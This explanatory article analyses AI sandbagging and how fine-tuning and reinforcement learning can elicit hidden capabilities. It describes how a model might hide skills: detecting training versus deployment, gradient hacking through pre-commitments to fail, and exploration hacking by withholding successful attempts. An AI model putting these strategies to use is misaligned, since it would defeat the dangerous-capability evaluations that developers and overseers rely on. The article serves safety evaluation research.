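# Why sandbagging is harder on tasks whose success can be checked and trained on

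## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Sandbagging means deliberately performing a task worse than one can. In AI safety, the word usually refers to a language model doing this on a test or on work its developers gave it. Developers rely on tests of dangerous skills, such as hacking, when they decide how to release a model. Some researchers also hope to hand much of the work of making AI safe to AI systems. Sandbagging would undermine both the tests and this plan. One remedy is to train the model on the task it is sandbagging. How well this works depends a good deal on whether the developers can supply correct answers, can only recognise success when they see it, or can do neither.

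Much of the discussion uses an example from Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI. In a June 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, he imagined an AI system that is given the keyboard of a computer with no network connection and has to hack the computer to make a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appears, the people watching know that the hack worked, even if they do not understand the method and would never have spotted it. Shulman's system was trying its best, because he wanted a way to test lie detectors and other safeguards against a real effort to get past them. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, changed the example so that the model knows how to hack the computer but very strongly does not want to, and the humans do not know how. The question is then whether the humans can train the model to produce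 the banana anyway.

Carlsmith hypothesizes that if a "not-wildly-superhuman" machine-learning model is capable of some task, and people can check whether it has done the task, then, "with rare exceptions", they can get it to do the task using existing training techniques. He has in mind a large group that spends heavily on evaluation and uses whatever AI assistance it can get. The limit on the model's ability presumably excludes systems skilled enough to influence how training changes their own weights, which researchers call gradient hacking.

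A developer who wants useful work from a model loses only the tasks on which training fails, and can see which ones those are. The exceptions matter more to a developer who wants to conclude from a failure that the model lacks a skill, because that conclusion requires knowing beforehand that the task is not one of them. Carlsmith warned that the exceptions might be hard to identify.

He also stated a weaker hypothesis about "performable" tasks, which are tasks the evaluators can already do. It is weaker because people can check many more things than they can do, and because it requires less explanation. Evaluators who can do a task, or at least demonstrate it, can train the model towards the actions it should have taken. In the blue banana case, they do not know what those actions are.

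Carlsmith was "pretty unsure" whether the stronger hypothesis is true, and published it mainly to give researchers a definite claim to investigate. He saw two points in its favour, that the model already has the knowledge and that the check provides a signal for drawing it out. His case against it was a model that produces only failed break-ins. It is hard to see how trainers who have never seen a successful break-in would move the model towards one.

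### How training changes a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a text into probabilities for what comes next. Pre-training on a huge body of text gives the weights their first useful values, and later training mostly adjusts them further by the same method, gradient descent. The developer defines a loss, which is high when the model's output is bad. The training software uses calculus to work out which direction to change each weight so that the loss falls, changes all the weights slightly, and repeats the process many times. One step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to every weight, and η is a small step size.

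*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes fine-tuning as updating the weights of a pre-trained model on a supervised dataset for the desired task. The paper studied prompting as an alternative, in which the user puts instructions or a few worked examples into the input and the weights don't change. Both are forms of elicitation, which means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, whom Carlsmith quotes, set a more exact target for elicitation by training, which is that the average reward during training should be as high as it would be if the model were trying to do well.

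In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with an answer the developer wants. The loss for an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to that answer, so the loss falls as the answer becomes more likely. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* (2025) uses chess as an example. The trainers collect positions and the moves human experts chose in them, and gradient descent makes the model more likely to choose those moves.

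Reinforcement learning does not require answers in advance. The model produces many attempts at a task, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a numerical reward. For the blue banana, the rule could be as simple as 1 if the banana appears and 0 if it does not. Training then makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Expert iteration is the simplest method that Redwood Research describes. The trainers keep the best attempt at each prompt, fine-tune the model on those attempts, and sample again.

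Training on expert examples and reinforcement learning can use nearly the same arithmetic to change the weights, but their examples come from different sources. An expert's chess move is available whatever the model does. In reinforcement learning, the model itself has to produce a successful break-in before training can reward it. Exploration hacking is when a model avoids producing successful attempts so that training never gets to reward one.

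### Which tasks people can demonstrate or check

Chess at the level of a good human player is a demonstrable task, since evaluators can supply correct examples to train on. The blue banana task is checkable but not demonstrable, because evaluators can reliably tell whether the model has done it but have no examples to train on. For some tasks, evaluators can neither check success reliably nor supply correct examples. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that could produce excellent ideas for alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) when nobody can tell which ideas would work. Trainers can reward the ideas that look good to them, but this may not elicit the model's best ones.

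The same activity can fall into different groups depending on the level of skill. Professionals can demonstrate strong Go, but before DeepMind's program AlphaGo, nobody could demonstrate play far beyond the best humans. The rules still determined who had won each game, and Redwood Research attributes AlphaGo's superhuman play to training on games that the program generated itself. Similarly, for most skills that people care about in evaluations, a human example may be available for an easy version of the task but not for a hard one.

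The limits of checking are less clear. Carlsmith deliberately left the term loosely defined, and noted that a model which interfered with people's eyes so that they seemed to see a banana would have to count as defeating the check. A reader replied to the post that a sufficiently intelligent system might build a fake solution that looks more convincing than a real one, in which case people may be able to do more than they can verify. Another reader answered that such a task is not checkable in Carlsmith's sense. That is right by definition, but it does little to address the worry, because the hypothesis then covers fewer tasks. Later in the discussion, it was conceded that the domain might be rather small.

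The problem is sometimes less serious in tests of dangerous skills. The same thread gives the example of a model told to hack a computer and turn the whole screen green. If the model hacks the computer but leaves one pixel unchanged to fail on a technicality, the evaluators have still learned that it can hack the computer. The failure would matter more if they wanted the work done properly.

### Three kinds of evaluation and what each one assumes

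In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Evan Hubinger draws a similar division by asking what must be true for a test result to be trustworthy. He separates capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test when it would try. He then sorts behavioural evaluations, which judge a model by its outputs, according to the training that comes before the test.

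An evaluator may do no training for the task at all, and most evaluations were of this kind when Hubinger wrote. They depend on the model not gaming them, because nothing in the procedure penalises a wrong answer. A model that can recognise a test can give whatever answer serves it best. Hubinger doubted that evaluators could prevent this by making tests look realistic, because some facts about the world are easier to verify than to fake. His example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody knew how to factor it. A model could behave well until someone showed it the factors, which it could check by multiplying and which no evaluator could make up. Hubinger thought this kind of evaluation unreliable for more advanced systems and argued against building regulation around it.

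An evaluator may instead train the model on the task by reinforcement learning and then measure its performance. Hubinger's example is a model that learns, in a sealed environment, to rent cloud computers and use them to train other models. Evaluators choose reinforcement learning for such tasks because people can score attempts without being able to write out good ones. Training should also weaken a simple policy of failing on purpose, assuming there is no exploration hacking.

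The evaluation that Hubinger trusted most uses fine-tuning examples drawn from the same distribution as the test, a condition called "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. An evaluator might assemble multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, split them at random into two parts, fine-tune the model on one part and test it on the other. Because the answers are fixed beforehand, the model has nothing to explore, and the evaluator only has to assume that there is no gradient hacking. Reinforcement learning can never meet the i.i.d. condition, since the attempts it trains on depend on what the model does.

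Hubinger did not think training could answer every question about a model. If a model learns to rent cloud computers in training, that shows it can do so. Whether it would do so unprompted is an alignment question, and he thought answering it would eventually require evaluators to understand what goes on inside the model.

His classification closely fits Carlsmith's two hypotheses. The weaker hypothesis covers tasks on which evaluators could in principle run the i.i.d. test, and the stronger one adds tasks on which they can use only reinforcement learning. If evaluators can neither demonstrate nor check a task, they can only hope that the model is not gaming them.

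### What "capable" means

A hypothesis about what models are capable of needs a definition of "capable". In an early reply to Carlsmith's post, a reader argued that the obvious definition makes the hypothesis trivially true. The reader said that papers at the time treated a model as capable of a task if researchers could quickly fine-tune it to do the task. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that if people can quickly train a model to do something, they can train it to do that thing. The reader thought the claim was false or too vague to test on other readings.

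The reader listed cases in which an evaluator gives up too early. In one, someone works on prompts for a day and fails, then a colleague works for another day and finds a prompt that succeeds. In another, a developer spends $100 million on pre-training and $1,000 on fine-tuning, sees a 50% success rate and declares the model incapable, but a later fine-tuning run for $1 million reaches 95%. In a third, someone returns to GPT-4 in 2033 with similar data and computing power but ten more years of technique, and gets it to do something nobody could get it to do before. None of these cases requires a model to be hiding anything, so a hypothesis that any of them refutes isn't really about sandbagging.

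The repair that another participant proposed uses two different yardsticks:

- A model is capable of a task if it would start doing it after fine-tuning on a small, hypothetical set of demonstrations, of at most about 1,000 examples. The imagined authors of the set know how to do the task, and they have not tailored the examples to this particular model.
- Evaluators can get a model to do a task if they could manage it with a large real budget for research and computing, for instance 1% of what pre-training cost.

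The word "hypothetical" keeps the claim from being a tautology. In the blue banana case, a team of expert hackers might be able to write 1,000 demonstrations that would bring out the model's skill, but the evaluators have no such team and so lack the demonstrations. The model still counts as capable, and whether a generous budget and a view of the screen can make up for the missing examples is an empirical question. The objector accepted this as reasonable and reconsidered the cases. The $1 million run no longer counts against the hypothesis, since it is exactly 1% of the pre-training cost and evaluators may spend that much. The objector thought the return to GPT-4 in 2033 still would. The person who proposed the repair thought it depended on the effort, because two cheap attempts would show little and an expensive run in 2033 might have taught the model something new.

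The person who proposed the repair also raised a problem with its large compute budget. Using one per cent of pre-training compute is feasible for a few important skills, but doing so separately for 1,000 skills would take ten times the compute of pre-training. Attempts that use less compute will sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, and the hypothesis would then look false even though no model had sandbagged. The hope offered in reply was that intensive training on perhaps ten skills would remove the general tendency to hold back, so the others would not need separate treatment. This is a guess about how training generalises, and the exchange included no evidence for it.

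The repair used a different definition for models that might be able to gradient hack. Such a model is capable of a task if it would do the task whenever doing so served its goals. Another participant read "capable" this way for every model, and described a model that hides a software vulnerability from its testers so that they do not patch it, then exploits it after release. Hubinger's definition of a capability evaluation is close to this. This goal-based definition is closer to what evaluators fear, but it is hard to test because nobody can simply observe what a model would do if its goals called for something else. The definition by demonstrations can at least be tested on tasks that have demonstrations.

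Any such cut-off also falls on a continuum. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) leaves the weights unchanged and uses gradient descent to tune a string of artificial input tokens. It measures how far away a skill is by how long a string the skill needs. Getting a model to repeat a single token took a very short string, while chess kept improving with hundreds of tokens. These distances are rough, because they depend on training settings and stopping a run early can mislead. They still suggest that 1,000 demonstrations is a convenient place to draw the line, and that some skills will fall just on either side of it.

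### Hiding a skill and declining to learn one

Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of sandbagging. A model may hide a latent capability by deliberately doing worse at a task than it can. It may also fail to live up to its potential by deliberately not learning a skill that its developers are trying to teach it.

Experiments have shown that a model can retain a skill even when its outputs show no sign of it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) used small, artificial tasks and defined capability by the network's internal layers as well as its final output. In some cases, fine-tuning had put what the paper calls a wrapper over an ability from pre-training. When the researchers removed the wrapper, or trained the model to forget it, the model did well on the original task again. These networks were not acting strategically, so the result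 is evidence that skills can be hidden, but it is little evidence about whether a model would hide one on purpose.

Hidden skills are the main concern in tests for dangerous capabilities, where evaluators need to know what the model can already do. They also matter when one copy of a model monitors another, because a model that can devise a subtle attack can probably recognise one too, and the monitoring copy may choose not to report it. Declining to learn matters more when developers want specialised work, such as safety research or producing training data for other models. It wastes the developers' effort, but a model that never acquired a skill cannot use it against them.

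Carlsmith's hypothesis assumes the model can already do the task, so it is about hiding an ability. In practice, it is hard to tell from outside whether a model is hiding a skill or lacks it. A training run that uses 1% as much compute as pre-training can bring out an existing skill or teach a new one, and the final score may look the same in both cases.

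## How training on correct answers removes deliberate underperformance

Suppose a model could work out that the answer to a multiple-choice question about biological weapons is B, but has learned to avoid the correct answer on questions like this. Evaluators who know the answer can fine-tune the model on the question followed by B.

### One step of training on an avoided answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score for every possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token a has score z_a, its probability is exp(z_a) divided by the sum of exp(z_b) over all tokens b.

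If the model gives the correct token probability p, the loss is −ln p. The slope of the loss is p − 1 with respect to the correct token's score, and with respect to any other token's score it is that token's probability. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) writes this gradient as the model's probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct token and a 0 for every other token. Gradient descent therefore pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to 1 − p and pushes each other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability.

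If the model gives the correct answer, B, a probability of 0.000001, the loss is 13.8 and the push toward B is 0.999999, close to its maximum of 1. The push weakens only as the model gives B a higher probability.

| Probability of the correct answer | Loss | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Making the correct answer rare therefore does little to protect sandbagging from this training. Suppose there are only two possible answers and training adjusts their scores directly, with a step size of 1. A correct answer that starts at a probability of one in a million passes 50% on the eighth step, and one that starts at one in a billion passes it on the eleventh. Real training adjusts weights, and each change affects many answers at once, so these counts don't predict how long a real run takes. But the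 gap in scores that training has to close grows only with the logarithm of the answer's rarity. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can't reward the correct answer until the model produces it, which would take about a million attempts for the one-in-a-million answer.

The same arithmetic applies to long answers. The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is the sum of the losses on the tokens. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) sets this out for expert solutions to physics problems. Before each prediction, the training software supplies the expert's earlier tokens, so a model that would have gone wrong in the first line is still trained on the tenth as if it had written the first nine correctly. If the model sandbags by flipping one sign in an otherwise good derivation, most of the loss comes from the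 token where the expert wrote the correct sign.

Since the model already has the skill, training only has to get the model to use it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025) argues that this should take few examples, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, like "do not refuse". Roger (2025), in *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, makes the same comparison, noting that it is hard to get harmful answers by prompting a model trained to refuse, but fine-tuning on about ten harmful examples is enough. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to bring out a skill in models that otherwise show it only when the prompt contains a password.

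### What happens to the disposition to sandbag

Buck Shlegeris and Julian Stastny of Redwood Research describe two ways fine-tuning might stop a model from sandbagging at chess. It might remove the disposition to sandbag, at chess or in general. Or the model might keep the disposition but stop sandbagging on inputs like the training examples. For instance, it might come to treat these chess positions as a bad opportunity to sandbag, or acquire a reflex to answer questions about chess moves accurately.

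Evaluators who want to know how well the model plays chess don't need to find out whether its disposition to underperform survived training. If the test positions are like the training positions, the model plays them properly either way. The difference matters once someone uses the model for other work, where a surviving disposition could make it underperform again.

Evidence on how often fine-tuning removes a disposition altogether is limited. *Suppression hierarchy*, an undated project page, reports an experiment in which researchers planted three hidden objectives in models from three families, then tried to remove them with five post-training methods. Only supervised fine-tuning reliably removed the objectives. However, the researchers had also used supervised fine-tuning to plant them, which may have made them unusually easy to remove in the same way. An objective that a model acquired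 over a long pre-training run might be harder to remove.

### Why training and evaluation inputs must match

In *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning* (2024), Fabien Roger presents an argument by Ryan Greenblatt that shows how strong the guarantee can be when the training inputs match those the model sees later. In the example, an organisation has a billion tasks with one-token answers, such as saying whether a piece of code contains a bug. People label a random 1% of the tasks, and the model trains on those labels, then does the other 99%. A model that wants to fail on purpose cannot tell which tasks have labels. If it fails on labelled tasks, training soon removes the habit, so it should manage only a few deliberate failures during training. There are 99 times as many unlabelled tasks, so it can deliberately fail at most a few hundred times among a billion answers.

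The argument breaks down for long answers. During training, the text before each token comes from a person. When the model answers on its own, it has written that text itself, and it may be able to tell. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a model that learns to imitate functions of exactly 100 lines. The model may often miss the length, because it is hard to hit in one go, but it can easily see that a finished function has 97 lines. A sandbagging model could conclude from such a slip that no person wrote the text and that it is therefore not in training. It could then fail from that point on without training correcting it.

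Their remedy is to let the model write the beginning of an answer, ask a person to continue it, and train the model on the continuation. The model can then no longer tell that training is over by seeing a beginning in its own style. They suggest pieces of around 200 words for models like those of 2024. A reader pointed out that this is very close to DAgger, an established algorithm for teaching a system to copy an expert. Researchers in that field already knew that small errors make such a system drift into situations the expert never demonstrated. A sandbagging model might also take advantage of the drift.

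Models that reason at length before answering create another mismatch, because people can usually supply a good answer but not the reasoning the model would have written first. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* (2026) trained such a model on answers with the reasoning left empty. The model then reasons during the test but not during training, and a sandbagging model could use that difference to tell training from testing. The researchers also tried keeping the model's own reasoning and attaching answers from a weaker, trusted model. This made the model worse, because the reasoning and the answers often disagreed. In one case the reasoning described finding prime numbers with a sieve, but the attached program did something else. When the researchers kept only the pairs that agreed, training did not make the model meaningfully worse.

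In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026), Ryd and colleagues built a model that sandbags, then tried to recover its performance by fine-tuning it on a weaker model's answers and then applying reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* reports that, with the weakest supervisor, training recovered 88% of the model's performance in mathematics and 99% in science, but 36% and 60% when the model could tell training from deployment. In some of these latter runs, fine-tuning reduced the sandbagging, but reinforcement learning brought part of it back as the model learned to answer correctly in training while still sandbagging in deployment.

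Even without a clue in the input, a model may be able to guess which answers the evaluators have. Shlegeris and Stastny imagine a model that sandbags on inputs it predicts are unlikely to appear in the training data. Fine-tuning would then teach it more precisely where not to sandbag. Roger describes a model that has learned that its evaluators have good solutions for programming but not for mathematics. It could sandbag only on mathematics, and fine-tuning on programming wouldn't stop it. Evaluators can make such guesses harder by choosing the training tasks at random from everything they intend to test.

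Even a randomly chosen training set can miss the tasks a model sandbags on when there are few tasks. The Redwood Research essay on capability elicitation describes a hypothetical case in which a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. The model sandbags on only one of them, collusion between AI systems. There is an even chance that collusion is in the test half, in which case the model is never trained on it. If a model sandbags on a fraction f of questions, a random training set of n questions misses all of them with probability (1 − f)^n. For a model that sandbags on 1% of questions, a training set of 100 misses them all 37% of the time. A larger set will probably include a few, but they add little to the average loss, so the model may still sandbag after training. This is harmless if evaluators want an average score, but it could be serious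 if a single dangerous ability among many would change their decision.

### How much performance demonstrations can bring out

When the inputs do match, Shlegeris and Stastny argue that demonstrations bring performance up to the lower of the demonstrators' own level and the level at which the model can imitate them. The loss, −ln p averaged over many examples, is lowest when the model gives each answer the same probability as the demonstrators do, so training brings the model as close to the demonstrators' performance as it can get.

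Training on demonstrations does not teach a model to outperform its demonstrators. If a grandmaster played a good move and the model would have found a better one, the better move counts as a wrong answer, and gradient descent lowers its score.

If a chess model still plays worse than a grandmaster after fine-tuning on grandmaster games, it was probably below that level before. If it now plays as well as a grandmaster, it might have been superhuman all along, so the result shows only a minimum for its ability. Failure at a dangerous task after such training is therefore reassuring only if the task requires no more skill than the demonstrators have. When the demonstrators are human, this excludes tasks that require superhuman skill.

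A model that still fails a task after training on human demonstrations may be unable to use the demonstrators' method but able to succeed with its own. Shlegeris and Stastny, who credit the point to Roger, give the example of a model that fails when trained to imitate human hackers. It might still succeed if it divided the task up differently or reasoned in a way no person would. The Redwood Research essay on elicitation reports that AI agents working on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as people doing the same tasks. A model that copied the people would lose whatever it gains from checking so often. A sandbagging model could therefore hold back only on the parts of a task where its own methods work better than human ones. Demonstrations would never show those methods, so the training loss would never favour them.

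Fine-tuning can also damage a model. *Supervised fine tuning as a method for training based AI* describes tests of a model instructed to give plausible wrong answers to difficult mathematics problems. Training on 10 to 100 correct solutions almost completely stopped the model from trying to answer wrongly, but recovered only 50–90% of its performance because the training also made it worse at mathematics. An evaluator who saw only the final score would have underestimated the model even though it was no longer sandbagging. For evaluations of dangerous skills, this is a reason to leave a margin between the measured score and the level that would cause concern.

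### Gradient hacking

This argument assumes that the model cannot interfere with gradient descent. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes the usual picture of such interference, in which some kind of agent inside a larger network changes how the loss depends on the weights. Ordinary training would then serve the agent's goal as well as the training objective.

Evan Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* describes a model that has a goal and a general policy of keeping its commitments. The model commits to failing horribly at the training task if it ever notices that its goal has changed. A small change to the goal would then raise the loss, so gradient descent avoids making one. In another passage, quoted in the Redwood Research essay, Hubinger says the trick is for the model never to actually fail. If checking for a changed goal did make the model fail,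 gradient descent would probably remove the check. As long as the check never causes a failure, it doesn't raise the loss.

Protecting a goal does not by itself keep a skill hidden. Training could leave the goal unchanged and still raise the score of the correct answer, which is the second outcome Shlegeris and Stastny describe. To defeat the evaluation, the model would have to prevent that too, which is hard because of how training changes the weights. The change to each weight depends on how strongly training pushes on the scores and on how much the scores respond to that weight. The push depends only on the model's probabilities, so the model cannot reduce it while continuing to avoid the correct answer. It could only try to change how the scores respond to the weights.

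It is very hard for a model to block every change that training could make. In an ordinary language model, the last layer computes the score of an answer B by multiplying a list of weights for B with a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Training can almost always raise the score by changing those weights, so the loss on the training questions will fall. But this change also makes B more likely on other questions, whether or not B is correct there. A gradient hacker would therefore do best to leave only such shallow changes open. The model would then memorize the training answers and keep failing new questions, and evaluators could easily mistake this for a lack of skill.

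Hubinger thinks gradient hacking is difficult because the model would need detailed knowledge of how gradient descent acts on it. The model would have to predict the effects of arbitrary changes to its own thinking, then rearrange its thinking so that those changes had different effects. He expects evaluations with matched fine-tuning data to be trustworthy until models are well into the superhuman range, except for a model that has a database for recording its pre-commitments or one that can read and modify its own weights. Roger adds that a model has a lot of control over the words it produces, but gradient descent changes its weights without going through its reasoning. He also thinks that sufficiently smart models might find ways to stop the loss from falling.

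The Redwood Research essay suggests that developers could disrupt gradient hacking by adding noise to the model or by training only parts of it. Developers could test for gradient hacking directly by asking a model to do it, but a model with that ability might sandbag the test.

### The evidence from tamper resistance

Some indirect evidence comes from developers who have tried to make models resist fine-tuning. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public and strip out its safety training, which research on tamper resistance tries to prevent. One method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the safety properties survive. The essay *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* notes that fine-tuning can still consistently undo this resistance within several hundred steps.

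Either no weights exist that resist fine-tuning, or they exist and TAR cannot find them. The essay's argument works in both cases. A gradient hacker can act only through the model's outputs and internal activity. TAR's developers can use both, and they also choose the training data, control the optimiser and search directly for resistant weights. If they fail with these advantages, a model of roughly human ability should find it at least as hard to make its weights resist fine-tuning.

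The essay cautions that tamper-resistance methods may not be very good yet. *TamperBench* (2026) supports this worry, describing a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation in which studies differ in their attacks, assumptions and measures. It offers a common test of nine attacks on 21 models. The essay also cautions that the comparison assumes a model not hugely more intelligent than its developers and covers only supervised fine-tuning, while developers train modern models in many other ways.

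Timing is another difficulty, because developers usually add tamper resistance after pre-training, but a model that pursues its own goals might emerge earlier and have longer to entrench itself. Interventions during pre-training seem to last longer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered dangerous material out of the pre-training data, and the resulting models appeared to withstand more adversarial fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. This is weak evidence for gradient hacking, however, because those models resisted only by never having learned the material, whereas a sandbagging model has to stop training from bringing out a skill it already has.

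In the discussion of the essay, one reader brought up backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Removing one may require knowing the trigger. That is a serious problem for deployment, but it threatens an evaluation with matched data only if the trigger appears in the test and not in the training examples. Another reader thought that gradient hacking during supervised fine-tuning would be extremely difficult, but that exploration hacking in an earlier round of reinforcement learning might leave the model in a state that later fine-tuning fails to change. The tamper-resistance results don't rule this out.

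They also don't show that a short training run is safe. Training overcame TAR's resistance within several hundred steps, but evaluators who accept the argument for few examples might train on perhaps ten or a hundred answers and stop. A model with even that much resistance could still underperform after such a short run. Evaluators who want to rely on this evidence would need to train for at least several hundred steps before concluding that a skill is absent, and check whether the longer training is damaging the model.

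## How training on a checker's verdict works, and when it finds nothing to reward

When evaluators have no correct answers to train on, as in the blue banana case, how well reinforcement learning works depends mostly on how often the model succeeds before training.

### The training loop and its average push

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, write out the step that changes the model once a person or a program has scored its attempts. If the model has made M attempts y₁ to y_M at a prompt, the step replaces the weights θ with

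θ + η · (1/M) · Σ Zᵢ ∇ln π(yᵢ)

where π(yᵢ) is the probability the model gives to attempt yᵢ, η is the step size, and Zᵢ is a multiplier that the algorithm computes from the scores. In REINFORCE, a simple algorithm from 1992, the multiplier is just the reward. A successful break-in has a multiplier of 1, so it moves the model exactly as the same text would if an expert had written it. A failed break-in has a multiplier of 0 and doesn't move the model at all.

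Suppose only one answer succeeds, and the model gives it probability p, which softmax computes from a score z. The average reward is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, so the average push on z from reinforcement learning is the slope of p with respect to z, which is p(1 − p). Training on a demonstration raises ln p instead, so its push is the slope of ln p, which is p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p. Counting attempts also gives p(1 − p) for reinforcement learning, because a fraction p of attempts succeed, each giving a push of 1 − p, and the rest give none.

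If the model already succeeds half the time, the average push from reinforcement learning is 0.25, which is only half as strong as the 0.5 from a demonstration. If it succeeds once in a million attempts (p = 0.000001), the average push is about 0.000001, while a demonstration's push is 0.999999, roughly a million times stronger. In the example with two possible answers and a step size of 1, training on demonstrations raised the probability of a one-in-a-million answer above 50% in eight steps. Reinforcement learning would need about 500,000 steps, even if each step averaged over enough attempts to remove the effect of luck.

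Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a more general version of this in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. The average push on a prompt shrinks towards zero as the rewards of the model's answers become more alike, however far the model is from the best possible reward. To test whether the problem comes only from failing to find good answers, they used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the average push exactly from every label's reward. They trained each model to spread its probability evenly over a few labels per example, then rewarded a label outside that set for some examples. Reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, but supervised fine-tuning quickly did.

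For a simple linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, while the time supervised training needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/σ. When rewards are pass/fail and success is rare, σ² is close to the probability of success, p, which is why the two-answer example takes 500,000 steps. The networks in these experiments were small and none was sandbagging, so the slowness comes from the training method and doesn't require a model that resists training.

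### How many attempts a first success takes

In practice, training can't compute the average update over all possible break-ins. It samples attempts, and can reward a break-in only if one occurs among them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Probability of success per attempt | Push from a demonstration | Average push from reinforcement learning | Chance of a success in 100,000 attempts |
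|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000000001 | almost 1 | 0.000000001 | 0.01% |
| 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 9.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 99.995% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | almost 100% |

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, trainers need about 0.69/p attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success. That is roughly 700,000 attempts for a one-in-a-million answer and 700 million for a one-in-a-billion answer. Whether this is practical depends on the task. If the answer is a single word, 700,000 attempts take little compute. If each attempt is an hour of work on a computer, they add up to about 80 years of running time, although many copies can work at once.

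Better algorithms can increase the push from each success. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes one line of the standard method to divide by the number of successful attempts instead of the total number of attempts. Under the paper's formulas, the average push from N attempts is then (1 − p) × [1 − (1 − p)^N], which is the push from a demonstration multiplied by the chance of at least one success. At p = 0.000001 with 100,000 attempts, it is about 0.095, compared with 0.000001 for REINFORCE. With unlimited attempts, it would equal the push from a demonstration.

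The change doesn't help with a task when every attempt fails. The version of the algorithm that worked best in practice computes no gradient for such a task. Davis and Recht conclude that no algorithm of this family, however sophisticated, can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

### When every attempt gets the same score

Many developers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes as the "workhorse" for improving language models' reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO judges each attempt against other attempts at the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers, and the multiplier for each is

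(its reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the break-in and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful attempt gets a multiplier of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so training makes the success more likely and the failures slightly less likely.

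If all eight attempts fail, the average reward is 0 and every attempt differs from it by 0, so every multiplier is 0. (Programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The multipliers are also 0 if all eight succeed, or if a more detailed scoring rule gives all eight a score of 0.3. Many versions of GRPO also include a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. That term still affects training, but it contains no information about the task.

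Developers meet this problem in ordinary training. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that implementations typically skip a prompt when all its answers get the same pass/fail reward, and *NGRPO* (2025) describes a variant called DAPO that filters out such groups. According to *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026), the problem gets worse as training goes on, mainly because the model gets every answer right on more and more prompts. Those all-correct groups don't hinder an evaluator who wants to know whether the model has the skill, so the groups that matter for sandbagging are those in which every answer fails.

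Penalising the failures in those groups does little to make success more likely. When training lowers the probability of a failed answer, softmax spreads the lost probability over the other answers in proportion to the probability they already have. A one-in-a-million success therefore gets about a millionth of it, and nearly all the rest goes to other wrong answers.

Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that GRPO's multiplier for a success is √((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of success, so rarer successes get more weight. At p = 0.000001 the multiplier would be about 1,000. In practice the software estimates p from the group itself, so a single success among 64 attempts gets √63, or about 7.9. That still reinforces the success strongly, but at p = 0.000001 a group of 64 has only a 0.0064% chance of containing one.

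### Exploration hacking

A model that understood its situation might keep its success rate low on purpose. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as an agent strategically altering its exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome. Exploration means the range of things the model tries. The definition also covers a model that scores well but only in ways it prefers. Only the narrower case matters for sandbagging, where the model avoids successes so that training never rewards them.

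Exploration hacking requires much less of a model than gradient hacking does, because in reinforcement learning the model itself writes the examples it trains on. Jang and colleagues still list several conditions the model must meet. It has to recognise that it is in training and that its scores will change it. It has to be inclined to reason about this, work out which attempts would earn a high reward, and act on the conclusion consistently, even as training changes its weights.

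According to Shlegeris and Stastny, exploration hacking is easy when the model already knows how to take the action that would earn the higher reward, and that action is different enough from its failures that the model won't produce it by chance, even if the trainers add a lot of randomness.

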